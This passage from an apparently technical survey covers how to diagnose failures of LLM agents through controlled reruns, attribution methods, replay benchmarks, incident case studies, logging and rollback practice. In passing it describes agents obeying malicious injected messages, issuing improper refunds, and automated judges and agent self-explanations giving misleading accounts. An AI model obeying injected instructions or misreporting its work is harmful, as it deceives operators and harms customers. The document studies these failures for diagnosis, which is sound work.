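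Luan and colleagues did better by restarting from a step that looked suspicious and adding an instruction about the apparent error. This repaired 20.1% of the failures in one attempt, compared with 3.7% when they restarted from a random step without that evidence. However, they did not test reruns from the same suspicious steps without the added instruction, so some of these repairs may also have been due to luck.

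### Why an early step can look guilty

An agent that continues from a changed step makes all its later decisions afresh. A harmless early step can therefore seem important. In the support agent's case, suppose that the model refuses the improper refund 40% of the time when it makes the decision again, and that it always carries out whatever it has decided:

| Step at which the model chooses again | Reruns that end well |
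|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 40% |
| 2. Decide whether to refund | 40% |
| 3. Call the refund tool | 0% |
| 4. Write the confirmation | 0% |

Looking up the order did no harm. Repeating it helps only because the agent then also repeats the decision at step 2.

Shah's rule is to pick the latest step at which having the agent choose again still makes some failed runs succeed, meaning the confidence interval for the effect excludes zero. Here that is step 2, which Shah calls the point of commitment because the outcome is settled after it.

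The rule finds the last chance to avoid the failure, which may come after the original mistake. Suppose the agent sometimes reconsiders before paying, so that choosing again at step 3 rescues 10% of runs. With 20 reruns, the investigator could not distinguish 10% from zero and would name step 2. With 200 reruns of the same agent, the investigator would name step 3. Comparing the rates for all the steps is safer, because the drop from 40% to 10% still shows that most of the chance of avoiding the failure was lost at step 2.

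The rule also misses a mistake that the model makes every time. If the agent always obeys the malicious message, letting it choose again never helps, so the investigator has to force a different action.

### Dividing the effect between two steps

Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose a valid refund fails only if the agent opens an outdated policy at step 2 and then skips a date check at step 5. The agent makes each mistake 30% of the time, independently. In the failed run it made both. The investigator can keep either step as it was and let the model choose again at the other:

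| Steps kept as in the failed run | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9% |
| Step 2 only | 30% |
| Step 5 only | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

Together, the two mistakes raise the failure rate by 91 points, from 9% to 100%. Correcting either one alone lowers it by 70 points, so adding the two effects gives 140 points, which overstates their combined effect.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, solve this by averaging a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. Adding step 2 first raises the failure rate by 21 points (from 9% to 30%), and adding it after step 5 raises the rate by 70 points (from 30% to 100%), so its average contribution is 45.5 points. Step 5 gets the same share, and the two shares add up to the full 91-point rise. In a simulation with these probabilities, Shah's program estimated 44 and 45 points for the two steps, and about zero for a third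 step that had no influence.

A larger share does not mean a worse mistake. If the agent opened the outdated policy (step 2) 50% of the time but skipped the check (step 5) only 10% of the time, step 2 would get 27.5 points and step 5 would get 67.5. Step 5 gets more because the agent would rarely skip the check again, so retrying that step would probably have saved the run.

Shapley values also take many reruns to estimate. A run with 20 steps has more than a million combinations of steps to keep, so the program samples random orders for adding the steps. Even 50 orders, with 20 reruns for each added step, would take about 20,000 reruns. Some combinations may make no sense, such as keeping a refund call but removing the step that looked up the purchase. Shah checked the estimates only on simulated runs with known causes, so it is unclear how well they work on real incidents.

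### Correcting a run afterwards or while it happens

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to test how well language models diagnose other agents. Those agents worked in a simulated back office for an online retailer, where they handled product recalls, damaged stock and compensation for late deliveries. The simulation always responds to the same actions in the same way, so the researchers could restore any earlier state by repeating the recorded actions. They also checked that every result matched the original exactly.

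In the first test, a model reads a failed run and picks one step and one replacement action. The original agent then continues the run five times after the replacement and five times after its original action. The model's score is the difference between the two success rates. A program judges success by comparing the final records, including refunds to the cent, with the correct ones, so the test does not depend on a person's opinion of which step was decisive.

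Thirteen models diagnosed 62 failures, and their corrections raised the success rate by an average of 32.3 to 51.3 points, depending on the model. Grok 4.7 scored highest, but no difference between any two models was significant after adjusting for the 78 comparisons. Reruns without a correction succeeded 27.7% of the time from randomly chosen steps, but only 3.5% of the time from the first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. The second rate was low partly because the researchers had selected failures that rarely recovered from that point. The control rerun therefore has to start from the same step as the corrected one.

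A failure can have more than one effective correction. In one case, an agent sent an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models rewrote the email, and four or five of the five reruns succeeded with each rewrite, compared with one of five unchanged reruns. Two other models made the agent read a particular order at step 34, which led to three successes compared with none. *DoVer*, which describes another method of testing diagnoses by intervention, argues that this is why asking which single step was responsible is often the wrong question. Individual verdicts are also uncertain with so few reruns. If the correction had no effect, a gap as large as four successes against one would still occur about 21% of the time.

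Replay avoids one weakness of human labels, which is that a method can often match them by always naming the last step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that doing so agreed with the labels for 88% and 96% of the failures in two sets of runs. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

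In the second test, five models each watched 87 runs as they happened and could replace one irreversible action per run before the agent took it. Nobody told the models which runs would fail, and 25 would have succeeded without intervention. On the failing runs, the interventions raised the success rate by 30.6 to 45.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The models intervened unnecessarily in 1 to 8 of the 25 runs that would have succeeded, with almost no effect on the results.

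Four models took both tests, supervising live runs and diagnosing finished ones. Three scored about the same on both, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points lower when supervising (95% interval 5 to 23). It intervened in every failing run, so it did not simply overlook the problems. In 40% of those runs, it intervened before the step it later identified as decisive, usually by making the agent read something, and the agent could still make its mistake afterwards. A company should therefore test a model as a live supervisor instead of relying on its diagnoses of finished runs.

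These results provide little evidence about intermittent faults, because the researchers kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely recovered when restarted. One agent also produced 41 of the 62 failures, and all of them came from one simulated business.

### CausalFlow's repairs

*CausalFlow* reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%:

| Benchmark | Task | Failed runs | Repaired |
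|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School maths | 330 | 173 (52.4%) |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 488 | 201 (41.2%) |
| SealQA Hard | Questions that need web searches | 146 | 32 (21.9%) |
| MedBrowseComp | Medical questions that need web searches | 335 | 149 (44.5%) |

CausalFlow's rates are hard to compare with ReplayRCA's because CausalFlow has no control with unchanged reruns. It also counts an agent as repaired at a step if just one of three replacements succeeds. An agent with a 20% chance of succeeding on any rerun would therefore count as repaired at a given step 49% of the time, even if none of the replacements were useful corrections.

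CausalFlow ran the corrected code against tests for Python programs. For the other three tasks, according to the paper's protocol, a language model predicted the outcome, so many of the results do not come from reruns. People checked samples of the repairs on the two web tasks and, of those they could judge, confirmed 90.9% on one task and 86.2% on the other.

The model that proposed repairs was also given the correct answer and told not to use it directly. In a smaller test, removing the answer lowered the share of successful proposals from 62.6% to 41.4% on SealQA Hard and by 6 points on MedBrowseComp. The share did not fall on the other two tasks.

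There are two more reasons to treat the figures with caution. The paper lists 947 Python problems, but its passes and failures add up to 1,011. On the maths problems, CausalFlow requires the agent to write its work in a special format. The agent's accuracy in that format was 75.0% before the repairs and 88.1% after them, and the same model answering normally also scored 88.1%. CausalFlow shows that a small edit can often turn a recorded failure into an apparent success, but it does not show how often the edited step had caused the failure.

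### From a step to a layer

Forcing the right action at a step can show that the step was decisive, but not whether the prompt, the memory or the model caused the wrong action. To find the cause, the investigator has to rerun the same step without forcing the action, and change the prompt, the memory or the model instead.

Two recent methods use reruns to test how the information an agent receives affects what it does. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps all earlier steps fixed, edits only the text the model sees before one decision, and compares its choices with and without the edit. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) keeps the environment the same and varies whether the agent's information about it is current, outdated or missing. If the agent fails only when the information is outdated, the task itself was not too hard.

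For the refund agent that opened the wrong policy page, the results might look like this:

| Change at step 6 | Successes in 20 reruns |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Force the agent to open the current page | 15 |
| Remove a stored note that recommends the old page | 14 |
| Remove a line about older orders from the system prompt | 5 |
| Let another model make this one decision | 14 |

The prompt line probably made little difference. The note and the model both mattered, since changing either one prevents most of the failures. The other model should make only this decision, and the original model should finish the run. If the other model finished it, as in Shah's program, the run might succeed because that model did better at later steps.

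The table still does not show why the agent has got worse since last month, because either the note or the model version could be new. The investigator would have to test last month's model version and last month's memory at the same step.

Step-level replay can also miss a cause that affects the whole run. Suppose a new version makes a fatal mistake at 2.5% of steps instead of 1%. Over 20 steps, the success rate falls from about 82% to 60%. Replaying the failed runs would identify a different decisive step in each, and none of those steps would look unusual. An investigator who replays ten failures and finds ten unrelated steps should suspect the version or another layer that affects every step.

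### What a replay needs

To rerun a step, the investigator must first restore the state before it, which is often only partly possible. *Trace2Eval* (2026) rebuilt the environments of recorded programming sessions and measured how closely the tools' results matched the originals. The average score was 0.82 at first and 0.92 after the environments were adjusted. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which studied agents that operate a computer's screen, allowed up to three attempts to restore each state because differences in timing sometimes made a replay diverge from the recording.

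Replaying the refund agent forty times must also not send forty refunds, so the later steps need a test copy of the payment service. For the steps before the change, the harness can return the recorded results instead of calling the services. But Luan and colleagues point out that a recorded success message does not recreate what the original call produced. If the agent opened a support ticket at step 3, the recorded result will show that the ticket exists, but the agent may fail at step 8 because the test database contains no such ticket. Unchanged reruns would then fail too, a sign that the test environment was not fully restored.

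To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 75%, the investigator needs about 12 reruns of each kind. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes about 80 of each kind. Testing every step takes more reruns and also risks false alarms, so the step with the largest effect needs a second test on fresh reruns.

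## What the cases share and a procedure drawn from them

A rerun can test a suspected cause, but someone has to suspect it first. In most of the eight cases below, the explanation people first favoured was wrong or incomplete.

| Case | First symptom | Favoured wrong explanation | Deciding evidence | Cause | From fault to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Complaints, then much lower test scores | Lost ability | Adding composite numbers; removing the formatting around code | New answering habits and flawed tests | No fix reported |
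| Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench | A score of 42% | Weak model | Reading the grader and the tasks | Faulty grader and tasks, restrictive harness | Not stated |
| Claude, August 2025 | Complaints of worse answers | Normal variation or deliberate savings | Small programs that reproduced the token errors | Three serving faults | 8 to 42 days |
| Claude Code, spring 2026 | Complaints of forgetfulness and lower intelligence | A weaker or rationed model | Change records, reproducing the bug, removing prompt lines | Three product changes | 4 to 49 days |
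| ChatGPT's goblins | Complaints of overfamiliarity; a researcher noticed the words | An internet trend | Rates with and without the Nerdy prompt during training | The Nerdy reward (inferred) | Still present five months after the first count |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | Lower debugging scores | Weaker model | Scores by type of task | A stricter filter (probable) | Deliberate change |
| Lumivate's ordering agent | Confirmed orders not placed | Nothing wrong, according to an automated judge | Human review | A tightened confirmation rule | Not stated |
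| Meituan's order lookup | The agent described the wrong order | None published | None published | The lookup tool, the model or both | Not stated |

Most of these accounts come from the companies whose systems failed, and companies tend to write up incidents that were hard to solve or widely noticed, so the table can't show how often each layer is at fault in ordinary work.

### Early warnings and false reassurance

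In five of the eight cases, people noticed the problem before any test detected it, but their reports were usually too vague to identify a cause. Specific reports were much more useful. Anthropic says users who posted reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the Claude Code faults.

Most of the false reassurance came from tests and automated judges. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline in 2025 and initially missed the one in 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that an automated judge at Lumivate flagged no failures in a batch of 100 rounds in which human reviewers found 23 real defects. That figure comes from a companion paper that had not yet been peer reviewed. Fixed tests can also raise false alarms, as they did with GPT-4 and CORE-Bench. An investigator can check a test by running it on a version with a known fault. After the 2025 incident, Anthropic developed evaluations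 that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones.

The strongest evidence came from controlled comparisons, in which investigators changed one thing, such as the numbers in the question, the line in the prompt or the chip that ran the code, and kept the rest the same. Nobody has published such a comparison for Fable 5, so the stricter filter is only the most likely cause.

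Five cases had more than one cause: GPT-4, CORE-Bench, both Claude incidents and the goblins, where the prompt and the training each contributed. The Meituan case may be a sixth.

### When dates help and when they mislead

Dates help most when different groups receive a change on different days, as Team and Max subscribers did when Claude Code returned to high effort. They help less when several changes arrive together, as the new model and the length limit did on 16 April.

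The date of the sharpest decline can also point to the wrong change. Complaints about Claude jumped on 29 August 2025, when a load-balancing change spread an existing fault. Reversing that change would probably have reduced the complaints but left the fault in place. The goblins had no single start date. Deng and colleagues note that a memory fault may surface long after the faulty write.

### What each channel can establish

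| Channel | What it can establish | Usual error | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | That something seems wrong, and for whom | Vague descriptions; complaints attract complaints | Independent of tests, but users influence one another |
| Change records | Which suspects exist and when each began | Missing entries, especially for suppliers' changes | High if software writes them automatically |
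| Version fields | Which model answered | The same name can cover different serving software | Depends on the provider's honesty and accuracy |
| Traces | What the agent received and did | Missing fields; coincidence looks like cause | Shares errors with everything derived from the log |
| Records outside the agent | Whether the task was done | No explanation of why | High |
| Production monitoring | When a rate moved | Averages hide small groups; the mix of users changes | Often derived from traces |
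| Fixed tests | Whether performance changed on those tasks | Too few or unrepresentative tasks; a faulty grader | Shares errors with tests that use the same grader |
| Split tests | The effect of one change on real users | Too little traffic to reveal rare faults | High if the groups are random, though the metric may come from the log |
| Controlled reruns | Whether a suspect caused the failure | Incomplete restoration; too few runs | High, but depends on the saved case |
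| The agent's explanation | A lead to check | A plausible invention | Low |

Traces can record some possible causes more reliably than others. In the simulated attacks analysed by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the log recorded where the agent first encountered the harmful instructions in 96.65% of cases when they came from an online service, but in 69.31% when they came from local files, memory or tool descriptions. Counting only the cases where the log recorded this would therefore exaggerate the role of online services.

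An agent's stored memory is a poor way to check whether that same memory is correct. *MemDoctor* (2026) traces errors in an agent's memory by replacing the output of one stage at a time. Its method for checking answers against stored records can still accept a wrong value if every record and earlier version contains it.

The conversation history can provide a second source. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), researchers altered facts in an agent's working memory. The agent never recovered if it had already discarded the conversation in which it learned the fact. An operator who keeps the original conversation outside the agent can still compare it with the agent's memory.

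### Who can see what

Only the developer of a commercial model can inspect its weights, training data, filters and serving software, while the operator of an agent has the agent's memory, tool responses and business records. Some companies are both developer and operator, as Anthropic is with Claude Code.

Outside users can gather a lot of evidence from their own sessions, public release notes and whatever tests they can run. The audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, which InfoQ (2026) credits to Stella Laurenzo, covered 234,760 tool calls. It showed that behaviour had changed in those sessions, but Laurenzo could not restore Anthropic's earlier settings one by one.

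Outsiders have particular trouble detecting restrictions that a developer hides. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not readily tell which model was answering under Fable 5's name. According to Fortune, Anthropic estimated that the restriction it initially hid from users would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If the restriction applied to requests at random, a tester would need to send about 10,000 to have a 95% chance of encountering it. A tester who sent requests on the restricted subject would find it much sooner, but would first have to suspect what that subject was.

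### The procedure

Suppose the shop's refund agent used to complete 90% of its test tasks and now completes 70%. The steps begin with the evidence that is easiest to lose.

1. Preserve the failing case. Save the agent's full input, the raw tool responses, the memory and the state of the test database before anyone repairs anything. Then replay the case unchanged to see whether it still fails. A faithful replay is only a starting point, and *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) explicitly does not infer from matching observations that a repair would work.

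2. Confirm the change with a fixed test and a fixed grader. Run the same tasks as before, several times each, and rescore last month's transcripts with today's grader to find out whether the grader has changed.

3. List every dated change in all seven layers. Include routine changes, changes by the model's provider and the suppliers of tools, and shifts in who uses the agent. Mark the layers for which no records exist, because an empty entry doesn't mean that nothing changed.

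4. Divide the results by version, user group and type of task. It also helps to separate new sessions from resumed ones and one platform from another. If the investigator tries many divisions, the most striking one needs confirmation on new tasks.

5. Rank the causes by how well they explain both the affected and the unaffected groups, and by how likely each was beforehand. Leave some probability for a cause that isn't on the list, and consider pairs of causes if one release changed several things.

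6. Run the cheapest test that separates the leading causes. If the shop suspects either its own harness or the provider's model, it can send the same tasks straight to the model with last month's prompt.

7. Restore the suspected layer and keep everything else as it is. Suppose the old prompt raises the rate to 82%. Put the new prompt back on a test copy, and if the rate returns to about 70%, a coincidental repair elsewhere becomes an unlikely explanation. Nobody should reintroduce a fault that could leak data or send real payments, unless the test copy is fully isolated.

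8. Look for a second cause. The old prompt recovered 12 of the 20 lost points, so 8 are still missing. With 200 separate tasks behind each score, the 95% interval for the missing part runs from about 1 to 15 points, and it is probably real. A repair that works for one group may also leave others affected. In September 2025, the notices in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the affected models only ten minutes before announcing that the root causes were known and mitigations in place.

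9. Report the confidence in each cause and what remains unexplained. For the shop, that might read: "The prompt edit caused a loss of about 12 points (95% interval 4 to 20). We have not explained the other 8. We have not tested the provider's new model version." A reader can then judge whether to continue.

A small team won't complete all nine steps for every failure. If one customer's refund failed because a password expired, the payment service's error message and a successful retry are enough to confirm the cause.

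### What to record for each run

Most of the procedure depends on records that someone started keeping before the fault appeared.

| Part of the run | What to record | What might otherwise go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The requested model, the model that answered, the platform and the time | A different fallback model, such as Opus 5 in place of Opus 4.8 |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, temperature, token limits and any random seed | A lower default effort |
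| Prompt | The full text that reached the model | One added line |
| Memory | A snapshot identifier, the search query, its filters and the records returned, in order | An outdated record ranked above the current one |
| Tools | Definitions, permissions and raw responses | A renamed field that became an empty list |
| Safety policy | The filter's version if known, the stop reason and the category | A blocked task counted as a failure |
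| Harness | The code version, limits and reason the run ended | Deleted context or a timeout |
| Grader | The code, or the judge model and its prompt, with each verdict | A changed rule for passing |
| Environment | The database state and the position in any random sequence | A replay that started from a different state |

If the agent searches its memory with an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can find similar passages, the record should also include that model's version. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds to the record the rule for splitting documents into chunks. Changing either can alter what the agent retrieves, even if the stored documents stay the same.

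The shop can store each prompt or tool definition once and give every run a hash, a short code computed from the content. Two runs with different prompt hashes had different prompts. Matching hashes show only that the hashed content was the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's replays had identical hashes but still diverged because of a random sequence that the hashes left out.

Records from different tools also need shared definitions. Wang and colleagues warn that records with the same structure can still differ in meaning. For example, one log may record "success" when a service replies, and another when the customer gets the refund.

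### Storage, privacy and computing

Complete records can be large. In Mercor's professional-services test, the returned Fable 5 used about 1.29 million tokens per run. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 5 megabytes, so 10,000 runs a day would fill about 50 gigabytes. If the token count includes earlier text that the harness resent at each step, storing each passage once would take much less space. An operator can also save space by keeping identifiers for every run but full content only for failures and a random sample of successes for comparison.

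Privacy is harder to protect by compressing traces. A complete refund trace contains names, addresses and perhaps card numbers. The operator can limit who reads it and delete it after a fixed period, but an investigation that starts after the deletion will have less evidence. Removing personal details can also remove the cause. If a safety filter blocked a message because of its card number, the redacted message will pass. An invented number in the same format is safer for the replay, provided the investigator checks that the filter still blocks the message.

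Repeated testing costs money even when nothing is wrong. AI Stupid Level's *claude-fable-5 Benchmark & Live Performance Score (2026)* describes outside monitoring with CUSUM, a method that adds up small shortfalls over time. Suppose the usual score is 80, and the method ignores the first 2 points of any shortfall and raises an alarm when the total reaches 15. A score of 75 adds 3 points a day, so five such days in a row raise the alarm.

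AI Stupid Level puts the price of its full set of tests for one Claude model at $38.65 a day, or about $1,175 a month. A single daily reasoning test accounts for 69% of the cost, while 24 short checks cost $4.26 in total. An operator could run the short checks every hour and the reasoning test only on days when the short checks signal a change. Ordinary code is even cheaper to check because Lumivate's tests of it don't call a model.

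### Why not roll everything back

All this may take too long when customers are angry. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends restoring a known-good configuration in under five minutes and rehearsing the rollback every quarter. The known-good configuration may be older than the previous one, which might have been in service for only an hour. AWS says teams without tested rollback spend hours debugging under pressure, but it gives no data.

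If customers are losing money or the agent is exposing private data, the shop should save the failing case and roll back immediately. It can look for the cause afterwards on a test copy. If the release contained nothing the shop needs, it may reasonably leave the cause unexplained.

A release that causes a fault usually contains useful changes too. Suppose one of its eight changes broke refunds. Rolling back the whole release also removes the other seven, and the fault will return when someone releases all eight again. If one change causes the fault alone, the engineer can find it in three tests on a test copy, restoring half of the remaining suspects each time. If two changes cause the fault only in combination, the engineer has to test combinations.

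Rolling back the configuration doesn't undo everything. The provider may have withdrawn the old model, and restoring a prompt does not correct refunds the agent already recorded wrongly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix one bug after another in the same program. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when researchers reset the program each time and 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier work. A shop that restores last month's agent but keeps this month's damaged database could wrongly conclude that the release was harmless.

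A rollback can also leave the diagnosis open, as Anthropic's precautionary one on Sonnet 4 did in 2025.

AWS also advises matching deployment times to changes in quality. This still only allows the cause to be inferred, although AWS calls the attribution "direct instead of inferred", and the inference is weak when several changes share a date. Starting a new version on 5 to 10% of traffic, as AWS also advises, gives better evidence because both versions run at the same time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 68%, the shop would need about 120 tasks on the new version. At 5% of traffic, that would take roughly 2,500 tasks in all, and a fault that affects only a small group of customers would take longer to detect.
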